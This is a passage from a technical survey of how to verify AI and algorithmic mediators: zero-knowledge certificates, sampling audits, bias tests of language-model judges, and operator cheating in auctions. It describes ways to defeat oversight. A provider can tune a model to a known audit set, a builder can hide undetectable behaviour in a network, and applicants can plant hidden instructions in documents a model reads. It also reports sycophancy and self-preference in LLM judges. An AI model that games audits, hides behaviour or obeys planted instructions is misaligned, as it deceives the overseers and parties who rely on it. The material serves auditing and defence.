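The operator runs CROWN outside the proof and commits to all the lines, ranges and intermediate results. The circuit then checks each of them. In the example, the upper line must equal ReLU at both ends of the range, so it is 0 at −1 and 1 at 1. ReLU only bends upwards, so a line that meets it at both ends can't pass below it in between. For a lower line with slope a, the constraint a · (a − 1) = 0 forces the slope to be 0 or 1. The rest is matrix arithmetic, table lookups that separate positive from negative weights, and a final comparison of the bound with the limit.

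PANDA also supports S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, for which CROWN has to search for good lines. The distance between a line and a smooth curve is smallest either at an end of the range or where their slopes are equal. An S-shaped curve has any given slope at no more than two points, so a line can be checked over the whole range by checking at most four points, the two ends and any points where the slopes match.

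One of these points may lie outside the range, where the line needn't be above the curve. But revealing whether it does would leak information about the weights. For an upper line, PANDA therefore checks the right-hand point z with a product that covers both cases:

(r − z) · (line(z) − curve(z)) ≥ 0.

If z lies inside the range, the first factor is positive, so the line must not be below the curve at z. If z lies beyond r, the first factor is negative, so the line must not be above the curve there, a condition that CROWN's lines always meet.

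Zhong and colleagues tested PANDA on networks that recognize handwritten digits. For the largest, with 2.9 million parameters, generating a proof takes about 5 minutes and checking it takes about 10 seconds, both on a single processor core. Earlier proofs of this type could handle only about 100 parameters. Running CROWN without a proof takes less than half a second on the same network, so nearly all of the 5 minutes goes into the proof.

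They also ran FairProof on their own machines. On FairProof's network of 130 parameters, PANDA took 35 seconds and FairProof took 66 seconds, though FairProof's proof was much smaller and faster to check. FairProof couldn't finish any proof for a digit network with one hidden layer of 20 units. Four of the five attempts ran for more than an hour, and the fifth needed more than 512 gibibytes of memory.

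PANDA isn't ready to protect a mediator's secrets. The code Zhong and colleagues timed doesn't hide the weights, though they estimate hiding them would increase the proving time by only a small constant factor. Rounding is the more serious limitation. The proof shows that certain inequalities between integers hold, but Zhong and colleagues haven't shown that these inequalities guarantee anything about the network, even in its integer version. In their tests, PANDA confirmed every claim that CROWN had certified. This suggests that PANDA can prove true claims, but doesn't rule out that it could also prove a false one.

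Azkaban, another system from 2026, closes this gap. According to Zhong and colleagues, it proves the results of DeepZono, a method that tracks the set of possible values through the network, and analyzes rounding errors so that the conclusion remains valid. They report that PANDA is faster and has much smaller proofs, but give no figures. For a mediator, covering rounding errors seems more important than speed.

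| System | What the certificate covers | Largest network | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Same decision near one query, for any sensitive features | 130 parameters | 66 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 19 kilobytes |
| OATH | Gap in approval rates over the answers that users received | 42.5 million parameters (estimate) | 115 days (estimate); 83 minutes for logistic regression | the auditor takes part throughout | interactive |
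| FairZK | Bound on the gap in average scores, for any population with the stated statistics | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds | 16 seconds | 1,175 megabytes |
| PANDA | Linear limits on the outputs near one input | 2.9 million parameters | 226 seconds (ReLU), 334 seconds (tanh, an S-shaped function) | 10 to 14 seconds | 17 to 32 megabytes |
| Azkaban | Robustness near one input, with rounding included | – | slower than PANDA | – | much larger than PANDA's |

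The figures for FairProof come from Zhong and colleagues' comparison, and the 115-day figure for OATH comes from Zhang and colleagues. FairZK and OATH need one proof per model or audit, but FairProof and PANDA need a new proof for every query.

### Why a fair model can fail

A valid bound never certifies a model that breaks the limit, but a loose one can fail to certify a model that respects it. FairZK's formula shows how this happens. Suppose a logistic regression has one feature with a weight of 2, the groups' averages differ by 0.1, and nobody is more than 0.5 from their group's average. The bound is

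0.25 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 2 · 0.5 = 0.55.

If the two groups' distributions differ only by the shift of 0.1, the real gap in average scores is at most 0.05. The formula includes the other 0.5 because it has to allow for groups whose members are spread out very differently.

In a deeper network, the slack builds up from layer to layer. The fairest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on income data had a measured gap of 0.007, but its bound was 54.79. No gap can exceed 1, so this bound rules out nothing. The same is true of the bounds for all 18 models they tested, including the logistic regressions, whose lowest bound was 1.17.

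Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest using the bound as a score to compare a model with public reference models of the same architecture. Within each of their datasets, a lower score went with a smaller gap. But this pattern does not hold across datasets and architectures. A network for credit decisions with a gap of 0.014 scored 301, while one that predicted whether offenders would reoffend had a gap of 0.249 and scored 173. A provider that knows it will be judged by its score could also shrink the network's weights to improve the score.

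PANDA's bounds are much tighter but can fail too. Let the mediator's score be 0.8 + h₁ − h₂, where both neurons now compute max(0, d). They always cancel, so everyone scores 0.8 and gets the discount. But CROWN has to use the lower line for h₁ and the upper line for h₂. With a slope of 0 for the lower line, this gives

score ≥ 0.8 + 0 − (d + 1)/2,

which is −0.2 at d = 1. A slope of 1 also gives −0.2, this time at d = −1. PANDA can also work with slopes in between, and the best one, 1/2, raises the bound to 0.3, which is still below the cutoff of 0.5. The rule is perfectly fair, but the operator can't prove it this way.

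Splitting the range at 0 makes the bounds exact, because ReLU is a straight line in each half. Both neurons output 0 between −1 and 0, and both output d between 0 and 1, so both halves give 0.8. But every further split can double the number of cases, and the search can become as long as in exact verification. A failed certificate should therefore prompt a closer look at the model, but it isn't evidence that the model is unfair.

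### What the certificates would show about a mediator

A certificate that a decision doesn't depend on identity comes close to proving neutrality. FairProof would provide one if the missing comparison were added, and PANDA would if its range included every identity code, but both would cover only reports near one query. Both also assume that identity is a separate input. Many mediators have no such input, because Alice's report goes into the first position and Bob's into the second. Swapping the reports can move the input far from where it was, such as from (10, 90) to (90, 10), so a certificate for inputs near (10, 90) doesn't cover the swap.

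The operator could instead connect two copies of the network, give one of them the swapped reports, and prove that the difference

f(b, a) − swap(f(a, b))

stays close to zero for all reports a and b in some range. This fits the form of PANDA's statements, as long as the circuit enforces that both copies use the same committed weights. Unfortunately, the two copies should nearly cancel, just like the two neurons in the last example, and that is where linear bounds tend to be loose.

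For neutrality there is a simpler solution, which needs no bounds. Suppose the network outputs the probabilities of the joint recommendations. The operator can run it twice, once with the participants swapped, and average the results:

g(a, b) = ½ · [f(a, b) + swap(f(b, a))].

Exchanging a and b only exchanges the two terms, up to a swap, so g is neutral whatever the weights are. If the public circuit includes both runs and the averaging, an ordinary execution proof guarantees neutrality. In Chicken, this would turn the tilted rule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Each driver would then average 4.8, whereas under the tilted rule Alice averages 5.8 and Bob 3.8. The new rule is still an equilibrium, because 2 · 0.4 is more than 0.2. Every proof has to cover a second run of the network.

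Approving two groups at equal rates is different from treating equal claims equally. Suppose a mediator scores compensation claims from 100 large firms and 100 small ones, and approves every score of at least 50. If 60 large firms and 40 small ones reach 50, the rule treats equal claims equally, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. If raising the cutoff to 60 for large firms and lowering it to 40 for small ones leads to 50 approvals in each group, the rates become equal, but a claim that scores 50 now succeeds only if it comes from a small firm.

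OATH's standard procedure adjusts models this way, with a separate cutoff for each group, so a rule that deliberately violates neutrality can receive an OATH certificate. Such a policy may be justified, for instance if the scores underrate small firms' claims. But participants who were promised neutrality in the sense of the swap test should not accept equal approval rates as proof of it.

None of these fairness measures tests whether a participant can gain by misreporting, so a rule like Myerson's split-the-difference plan could pass a test of neutrality and still let participants gain by lying. Robustness is slightly more relevant, because if no report within ε of the true one changes the decision, a participant gains nothing from a small lie, though they could still gain from a larger one.

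PANDA's method could do more than this, although Zhong and colleagues didn't design it to. If an auction network outputs the chance of winning and the payment, a bidder's payoff is a linear function of these outputs, so a limit on the payoff from every possible bid is the kind of statement PANDA proves. In the earlier auction run by a single unit, h = max(0, b − 0.5), the buyer who values the item at 0.8 has a payoff of 0.6h. For bids between 0 and 1, the upper line gives h ≤ b/2, so he can't get more than 0.3, which is 0.12 more than he gets by bidding honestly.

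This bound equals the exact regret that the integer program gave, and a single line was enough to find it. In larger networks, the bound would usually be higher than the true regret, and the operator would need a separate proof for each true value.

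## Testing a committed rule on samples

The certificates in the previous section cover models with at most tens of millions of parameters, while language models have billions. An operator who uses a language model as a mediator can still run it on a sample of test cases and prove the results.

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS*, gave the first end-to-end demonstration of this for many kinds of model. Their system works as follows:

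1. The provider turns the model into a circuit and publishes a hash of the weights, a short fingerprint that serves as the commitment.
2. It picks a set of test cases.
3. It runs the model on every case and produces an execution proof for each.
4. It publishes the proofs together with the overall score.
5. Later, a user who doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights produced it.

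The simplest version discloses the model's output on every test case, which could reveal much of a mediator's rule. To avoid this, the provider can use another circuit that checks all the proofs, confirms that the weights never changed, and outputs only the score.

South and colleagues could do this only for small models, such as a network that recognizes handwritten digits and a tiny version of GPT-2. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered such proofs too expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. By November, Solberg's Sable could prove the execution of one request on a model of that size for 6.4 cents, so a test with 10,000 requests would cost about $640. An operator that keeps its weights secret would need a prover that hides them, such as FlashProve.

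*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses remote attestation instead, to tie a safety benchmark result to the model, test code and data. The attesting hardware has limited memory, so the models had to be smaller or compressed. *zkLLMPoT* uses zero-knowledge proofs to certify a committed language model through an objective similar to the training loss function.

### The audit set and the distribution

All of these methods prove how a model did on particular test cases. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) uses f for the property that a model does well enough on a given audit set, and F for the property that it does well enough on the whole distribution of cases from which the audit set comes. Auditors usually want to know whether F holds, but most published schemes prove only f.

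A model can have f without F if its provider knows the audit set in advance. Luck and colleagues certified a model at over 99% accuracy on a known audit set, but it scored below 30% on fresh data from the same distribution. They examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, often because the scheme allowed public test data or didn't say when the provider would see the data. FairProof and OATH were not among the six. South and colleagues' attestations have the same weakness when they use a public benchmark, because the provider can choose the model after seeing the questions.

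The solution is to do things in a safe order:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases from the distribution and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves in zero knowledge that the committed model passes on these cases.

The provider can no longer adapt the model to the cases, so the ordinary statistics of sampling apply. Suppose the auditor measures an error rate, such as the share of disputes in which swapping the two parties changes who wins. The probability that the measured rate differs from the true rate by more than δ is at most

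2 · exp(−2nδ²).

An auditor who wants a true rate of at most t accepts any model with a measured rate of at most t + δ. A model that meets the target then passes with high probability. A model with a true rate above t + 2δ passes only if the measurement is off by more than δ, so the auditor can be confident that a passing model's true rate is at most t + 2δ.

Luck and colleagues suggest n = 10,000 and δ = 0.02, which makes the error probability about 0.0007. With a target of 1%, a model passes if its measured rate is at most 3%, and the auditor learns that the true rate is at most 5%. Halving δ to 0.01 at the same error probability takes 40,000 cases.

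The auditor also has to limit retries. If a bad model has a 0.001 chance of passing, an operator who submits a thousand different bad models has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Each attempt needs fresh cases, because the operator has seen the old ones.

### How many draws for Chicken?

Suppose the mediator for Chicken is a large network that turns a random seed into a recommendation for each driver. There are too many seeds to check every one, but the auditor can draw some at random after the operator has committed to the network.

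For each seed, the circuit calculates what Alice would gain by daring whenever she hears "Yield", assuming that Bob obeys. If she hears "Yield", the gain is 1 when Bob also hears "Yield" and −2 when he hears "Dare". If she hears "Dare", the gain is 0. The average gain over all seeds is z − 2y, which must be zero or less.

These values span a range of 3 instead of 1, so the bound on the probability of an error larger than a becomes 2 · exp(−2na²/9). To estimate the average within 0.05 with a failure probability of 0.001, the auditor needs

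n = 9 · ln(2000) / (2 · 0.05²) ≈ 13,700 draws.

| Rule (x, y, z) | Alice's true average gain from disobeying "Yield" | Likely range of the estimate | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced rule (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −0.33 | −0.38 to −0.28 | she should obey |
| Tilted rule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | −0.2 | −0.25 to −0.15 | she should obey |
| Tempting rule (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | she should disobey |
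| Best equal split (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | undecided |

No number of draws can prove that the best equal split satisfies the constraint exactly, because its true average is right at the limit. The announced rule gives each driver 5 instead of 5.25, but it leaves enough slack for about 1,230 draws to confirm that Alice should obey. An operator who plans to rely on sampling should therefore choose a rule with some slack.

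The same 13,700 draws also estimate x − y to within about 0.033, with the same failure probability. This difference is 0 for a neutral rule and 0.4 for the tilted one, so the test would easily detect the tilt.

Sampling works less well for rare recommendations. Under the earlier rule x = 0.99, y = 0, z = 0.01, Alice's average gain from disobeying is 0.01, so a test with a margin of 0.05 can't distinguish it from zero. The mediator would tell her to yield in about 137 of the 13,700 draws. To estimate her gain from disobeying that recommendation alone to within 0.05, the auditor would need about 1.37 million draws.

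Sampling has the biggest advantage in large games. In the earlier game with 20 players and five actions each, each of the 400 obedience constraints has trillions of terms. If gains again span 3 points, about 24,500 draws are enough to estimate all 400 averages within 0.05, with a total failure probability of 0.001. The required number of draws grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints, since every draw provides data on all of them.

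Tests of obedience have another advantage when the rule's only input is the seed. The auditor knows exactly how the seeds will be distributed in use, as long as nobody can influence them. If participants also submit reports, the auditor has to guess what they will report, and they may change their reports once they learn how the mediator responds.

### Searching for profitable lies

To test whether a rule rewards honesty, the auditor must find the most profitable lie and estimate its gain. Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik (2019), in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, do this for several common auctions. They take a sample of the other bidders' values. For many pairs of a true value and a false report, they calculate the lie's average gain over the sample. The largest average is their estimate of the most a bidder can gain by lying.

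For example, suppose Alice and Bob bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The item is worth 1 to Alice, and Bob's bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If Alice bids 1, she wins but gains nothing. If she bids b, she wins with probability b and then gains 1 − b, so her average gain is b(1 − b). Her best bid is 0.5, which gains her 0.25 on average. The auditor can estimate this average gain from a sample of Bob's bids without knowing their distribution.

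The auditor can test only finitely many lies, and Alice's payoff jumps where her bid overtakes Bob's, so the auditor could miss a profitable lie between two of the bids it tests. Balcan and colleagues show that a fine enough grid of bids keeps this problem small in the auctions they study. Bob's bid varies from case to case, which spreads out the jumps, so only a few fall between neighbouring bids on the grid. With N samples, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

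The sampling guarantees cover auctions with simple, known formulas, not neural networks, whose outputs can jump at any input. Samples also can't measure dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, because it depends on every combination of reports, however rare.

Milionis and Pires (2026), in *On testing the incentive compatibility of single-parameter allocation mechanisms*, ask how many queries it takes to tell a truthful rule from one that is far from truthful. In the auctions they study, each bidder's private information is a single number, so their basic test only has to check whether the allocation is monotone. It has four steps:

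1. Pick a bidder at random.
2. Fix everyone else's bids at random.
3. Query the rule on two different bids from the chosen bidder.
4. Reject the rule if the higher bid gets less.

A truthful rule never fails this test. A rule is ε-far from truthful if at least a share ε of its outcomes would have to change to make it truthful. With n bidders, about n/ε queries are enough to detect such a rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. Milionis and Pires prove that no method can do much better. For 20 bidders and ε = 0.01, n/ε is 2,000.

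The records of a mediator's ordinary runs will rarely contain such matched pairs of bids, so an auditor has to create them and request execution proofs for both. ε measures how many outcomes would have to change, so it doesn't limit how much anyone can gain. A rule that violates truthfulness in one outcome in a million is very close to truthful by this measure, even if someone could gain a great deal by bringing about that outcome.

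### Rare exceptions

To find a single violation, the number of queries has to grow exponentially with the number of bidders. Ordinary test cases have the same difficulty with rare behaviour. Suppose a mediator favours Alice on one input in 10,000 and is neutral on all the others. The probability that 10,000 random tests all miss the exception is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37.

It takes about 69,000 tests to bring this down to 0.001. If the exception depends on a particular phrase or an exact number in a report, it may be so rare that no feasible number of random tests would find it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who builds a network can even hide behaviour in it that provably no efficient test can detect.

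Sampling therefore gives good evidence of how a rule usually behaves, but it is poor at catching an operator who wants to favour one person in one case. Partial execution proofs have a similar weakness because they check only random chunks of a run.

### Language models that decide disputes

Researchers have begun to test language models as mediators and judges. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) compared AI mediators with novice human mediators in disputes between people. The AI mediators were significantly better at reducing negative emotion and suggested more trade-offs. The evidence that they also helped the parties find more joint gains was weaker. These results suggest that AI mediators can be useful, but a biased mediator could also do well on all these measures.

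Other experiments measure bias directly. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 judge set-ups (models with different reasoning settings) decided which side should win.

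When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows five of the judges. Its last column gives the highest rate at which two of a judge's runs without arguments could disagree by chance, calculated from how consistently the judge decided the cases in those runs.

| Judge | Side presented first wins | Reversing the order changes the winner | Two runs without arguments disagree, at most |
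|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (larger thinking budget) | 51% | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 51% | 17% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger thinking budget) | 44% | 18% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 51% | 58% | 40% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5-nano chose the side presented first equally often, so an audit that checked only this average would rate them equally neutral. But GPT-5-nano behaved almost like a coin toss, which would choose the first side 50% of the time. Seven of the 20 set-ups had a statistically significant preference for the first or second position (the paper's text gives eight, but its figures support seven).

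Suttle and Lillis conclude that the order of the arguments matters well beyond random variation. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but chance alone could explain the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better control would repeat an identical prompt and count how often the winner changes.

An operator can remove the effect of order by running the model in both orders and drawing lots if the results conflict, which is a version of the averaging method from the previous section. With GPT-5-nano, however, the operator would have to decide more than half of these cases by lot.

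Stronger advocates also won more often, typically between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. Against the weakest advocates, the strongest won over 90% of the time with some judges. This isn't necessarily a bias, because a good judge should respond to better arguments. Legal substance made some difference too. When the same model argued both sides, the version given a summary of the real legal arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. Even so, a mediator that passes every swap test may favour the party who can afford a better advocate.

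### Who is asking, and in what words

Many people will use a language model to settle their own disputes. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 disputes with a statement from each side. They presented each dispute in four ways, varying only which statement came first and which one belonged to the user.

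Labelling a side as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.34 logits on average, which multiplies the odds of a decision for that side by about 11,000. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the shift was 16.10 logits. Telling the models to ignore which side was the user's didn't solve the problem. An instruction not to be sycophantic biased GPT-4.1 against the user by 5.94 logits. Both models are old, so these numbers shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the test is easy to repeat on any committed model.

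A better remedy is to hide which side the user is on. Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with random letters, put the question to a fresh copy of the model, and showed its answer to the original. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded answer in 79% of cases and Qwen in 85%, but more readily when that answer favoured the user. A mediator should therefore use the blinded answer as its final decision. If the circuit includes the step that replaces these labels, an execution proof can also show that the operator performed it every time.

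People also reveal something about themselves in how they write. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used 1,000 complaints to a US financial regulator to test whether this affects AI decisions. Two language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles that combined different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that outputs probabilities, then decided what remedy each version deserved.

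Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point. Changing relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style, so the gaps weren't small just because the models ignored the complaints. However, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites changed a material fact, but decisions still differed among those in which two independent language models found no such change.

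Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision reduced GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%. The same rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps and didn't make individual decisions more stable. An auditor should therefore test the whole process, including any step meant to reduce bias.

### A preference for its own writing

If the parties use language models to write their statements, the mediator may favour a party who uses the model it runs on. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Showing the models' names reduced this gap by 0.09 places.

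Each comparison uses rankings of the same answer, so the effect can't arise simply because some models write better answers. But a model that makes a factual error in an answer may make the same error when it judges that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes controlling for this kind of problem by comparing how often a judge favours its own wrong answers with how often it favours wrong answers from an equally capable model. This would help researchers explain the bias, but whatever the cause, Bob is at a disadvantage if Alice's assistant and the mediator run on the same model.

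*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found the same pattern in a setting closer to mediation. Four models judged conversations in which AI agents handled customer complaints, and each gave the largest advantage to agents from its own family. The effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other three. An operator could reduce this bias by using judges from several families.

### Neutrality and incentives

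Tests like these support claims about neutrality better than claims about incentives. For neutrality, the tester knows in advance which comparison to make, such as swapping the parties or changing a name. If the operator commits to the model first and proves the results on fresh cases, the tester can use the measured rate to set a reliable upper limit on how often the rule treats the parties differently in cases like those in the sample.

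Participants' incentives depend on the best lie or wording they could find, and a search for it gives only a lower bound on regret.

In Priest's results, the gaps between groups were tiny, which is good evidence that style did little to favour one group over another on average. But 2.6% to 6.3% of all pairs of versions of the same complaint had different outcomes. Since at most about half of the pairs for any one complaint can differ, at least 5% to 12% of the complaints must have had some versions that won money and others that didn't. Someone with access to the same model could try different wordings of such a complaint and submit one that wins.

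## Conditions outside the rule: inputs, choice of rule, updates and participants

Participants can lose out even when the operator has proved that its rule is fair and that it executed every run correctly. This is true even if the payoff assumptions are right, the circuit has no faults, and the operator has given the separate proofs that random draws and private delivery need. The operator may still use false reports, choose the rule too late or change it, and the participants may not behave as the proofs assume.

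### Reports that nobody sent

An execution proof shows what the rule gives for a given set of reports, but not where the reports came from. In a second-price auction where Alice bids $100 and Bob bids $40, Alice should pay $40. If the operator adds an invented bid of $99, the rule gives a price of $99, and the operator can still prove that it applied the rule correctly.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study operators who communicate with each participant in private. They call a deviation from the rules safe if each participant sees only what an honest operator could have shown them, had the other participants' private information been different. Charging Alice $99 is safe, because she can't rule out that somebody else bid $99. A mechanism is credible if no safe deviation gives the operator more, on average, than following the rules.

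The second-price auction isn't credible, because a seller can charge the winner almost her full bid. Akbarpour and Li quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail-in bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower.

Execution proofs stop some safe deviations but not others.

| What the operator does | Innocent explanation | Does an execution proof stop it? |
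|---|---|---|
| Charges Alice $99 when the recorded bids are $100 and $40 | Somebody bid $99 | yes |
| Invents a bid of $99 and applies the rule | Somebody bid $99 | no |
| Drops Bob's winning bid so that Alice gets the item | Somebody outbid Bob | no |
| Tells a buyer that the seller wants $95 when she asked for $80, and keeps the difference | The seller asked for $95 | no, if buyer and seller get separate proofs |

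To prevent the last two, the operator can publish a single list of sealed reports before anyone opens theirs, and use this list as the input to the proof. Each participant checks that their own report is on the list and that everyone else has the same list.

Bob also needs evidence in case the operator claims that his bid never arrived. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) describes a certificate for this purpose. Bob sends his sealed bid to several independent timestampers, with a zero-knowledge proof that he has paid a deposit. He collects enough timestamps that most must come from honest timestampers. The timestampers learn that a depositor has bid, but not which one or how much. Each deposit allows only one bid per auction, which makes fake bids more expensive, though an operator with enough money can pay several deposits.

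Fake bidders are the hardest problem, because an invented bid can be on the list from the start. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) points out that an online auctioneer could create thousands of them. Suppose Alice seals a bid of $75 and Bob one of $40, while the operator seals fake bids of $50, $60, $70, $80 and $90. After Alice opens her bid, the operator opens only the three fake bids below it, so she pays $70 instead of $40.

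In an auction already designed to maximize revenue, fake bids wouldn't increase the operator's average revenue if it had to open every bid, because a fake bid that is too high leaves the item unsold. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore fine the sender of every unopened bid and give the money to the winner. With a $20 fine, hiding two bids costs the operator $40, more than the $30 it gains. They prove that a large enough fine removes the incentive to cheat if very high values are rare enough. For some distributions of values, no fine is large enough, even with a single real buyer. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) uses a similar penalty, but destroys the deposit behind an unopened bid instead of giving it to the winner.

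Another remedy is to choose a rule that gives the operator no reason to invent reports. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a fake bid can't raise the price. In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and a seller who fakes competition risks driving out the last real bidder. However, bidders in a first-price auction have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them, and an ascending auction can take many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that, in their setting, no revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays can be credible, make honesty a dominant strategy and take only one round of bids all at once.

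If the reports are documents, the operator can also alter them before the model reads them, which Bicakci calls "input silencing". Even an authentic report may be an attack, because applicants can hide instructions to the model in white text or in a file's metadata. In the design for the funding agency, files are therefore cleaned before the model reads them. The record of each evaluation contains one fingerprint of the submitted file and another of the cleaned text, so an auditor can repeat the cleaning and check whether anything else was removed.

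### Choosing the rule after seeing who takes part

Suppose an operator has prepared two rules for Chicken. The tilted rule (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) gives Alice 5.8 on average and Bob 3.8, and its mirror image (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) swaps these payoffs. Both satisfy the obedience constraints, so the operator can give a valid property proof for either. If it tossed a coin between them before anyone signed up, each driver could expect 4.8. If it waits until it knows that Alice is a valued customer, it can pick the tilted rule and give her 5.8 on average.

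A proof that x = y would exclude both rules, but a proof of neutrality doesn't always solve the problem. In the trade fair example, an operator that wants to favour Alice or Bob can choose the definition of "neutral" that suits that person, then prove that its rule meets that definition.

Committing to the rule before anyone signs up prevents this, just as it stops a tax authority from writing an audit rule to fit the people it wants to audit. Under the guarantee that Canetti and colleagues define, if all the checks pass, the rule can depend only on what the operator knew before it published the commitment.

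An operator could get around this in two ways. It could publish commitments to both rules and later use whichever it prefers, so it should have to state in advance which commitment applies to which sessions. Bicakci has the agency sign a description of the approved configuration when it adopts the policy, and store that description in a public log. An operator may also know its participants long before they sign up, for example if they are regular customers. In that case, a public coin toss after the commitment can decide who takes Alice's seat and who takes Bob's. Each driver then has an expected value of 4.8 before the toss, even under the tilted rule.

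The operator may also change the rule between one participant and the next. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example in which only the seller knows her costs. Two bidders each value an item at $60 or $120, with equal probability (the paper's amounts are multiplied by 60 here). In a first-price auction, a seller with no costs should set a minimum bid of $60, and one with costs of $42 should set a minimum bid of $120.

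A seller with no costs tells Alice that the minimum is $60, and Alice bids $100. If the seller tells Bob the same minimum, she gets $100 whatever he bids. If she instead pretends to have high costs and tells Bob that the minimum is $120, he pays it half the time, and otherwise she still gets Alice's $100. Her average revenue rises to $110. Neither bidder can detect this, because an honest seller might have set either minimum.

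Announcing the minimum publicly removes this opportunity. So does a single commitment to a hidden minimum, if the bidders check that they all received the same commitment. Banchio and colleagues warn that the seller could still make a secret deal with one bidder before the announcement, but they show that the ascending auction remains credible despite such a deal.

### A certificate covers one version

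Suppose the operator proves that the best equal split for Chicken, x = y = 1/4 and z = 1/2, satisfies the obedience constraints. It then retrains the network, and the probabilities become 0.24, 0.24 and 0.52. Now 2y − z is −0.04, so a driver who hears "Yield" gains by daring. The old property proof is still valid for the old weights, and the operator can produce valid execution proofs for the new ones. Only someone who compares the commitments in the two proofs will notice that the proofs are for different networks.

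When the mediator is a language model, its prompt is as much a part of the rule as its weights. In Christian and Mazor's tests, an instruction not to be sycophantic changed GPT-4.1 from being biased towards the user to being biased against them. The commitment should therefore cover the weights, the prompt, the settings and any code that turns the model's output into a decision. If a mediator keeps a memory of earlier cases, its behaviour can change without any update. The property proof then has to cover every memory it might hold, or the operator has to clear the memory between cases.

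The simplest safeguard is for the participants' software to reject any run whose commitment has no property proof. The operator then has to keep the old version running until it has certified the new one.

A rule with slack can make this easier. If an update changes each of the three probabilities by at most d, then 2y − z falls by at most 3d. The announced rule has a slack of 1/3, so drivers will still want to obey after any update with d at most 1/9. The operator would need to prove that the update stays within this limit, which may be simpler than certifying the new network from scratch.

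If the certificate comes from tests on samples, each new version counts as another attempt to pass, so the auditor's limit on retries has to cover updates too.

### Participants who don't follow their interests

A proof that honesty is the best strategy doesn't ensure that anyone will be honest. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether language models bid honestly in a second-price auction. Three agents, with values such as 40, 65 and 90, bid for one item. Each of two models played 30 auctions. The table covers the winning bids.

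| Model | Item went to the agent who valued it most | Winner bid exactly its value | Range of winning bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 100% | 100% | 90 every time |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 3.3% | 75 to 100 |

An operator who checked only whether the right agent got the item would have seen no difference between the models. The 3.3% figure makes the smaller model look worse than it was, because its winning bids were only 0.93 too low on average. Its mistakes did no harm when the next bidder valued the item at 65, but they could have against a closer rival. An agent that values the item at 90 but bids 75 loses to a bid of 80 and misses a gain of 10. If it bids 100 against a bid of 95, it wins but pays 5 more than the item is worth to it.

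Albayaydh and Zhao warn that swapping the model behind a company's agent may change how the agent bids without anyone noticing. Their experiment covers only two fairly weak models, but stronger ones can also make bidding errors. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran second-price auctions with values up to $49. GPT-5 always bid its exact value. Claude Sonnet 5 did too under the standard rules, but its average error rose to $8.70 when the researchers reworded the rules to describe a "price to win" set by the other bids. In many of these cases, it correctly worked out the best strategy for a first-price auction instead of a second-price one.

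How much such mistakes matter to the other participants depends on the kind of guarantee. If honesty is a dominant strategy, honesty remains best for Alice however badly Bob's agent plays. The obedience constraint doesn't protect her from his agent's mistakes in this way. In Chicken, for example, Alice should dare when told to only if Bob's agent obeys "Yield" at least two thirds of the time.

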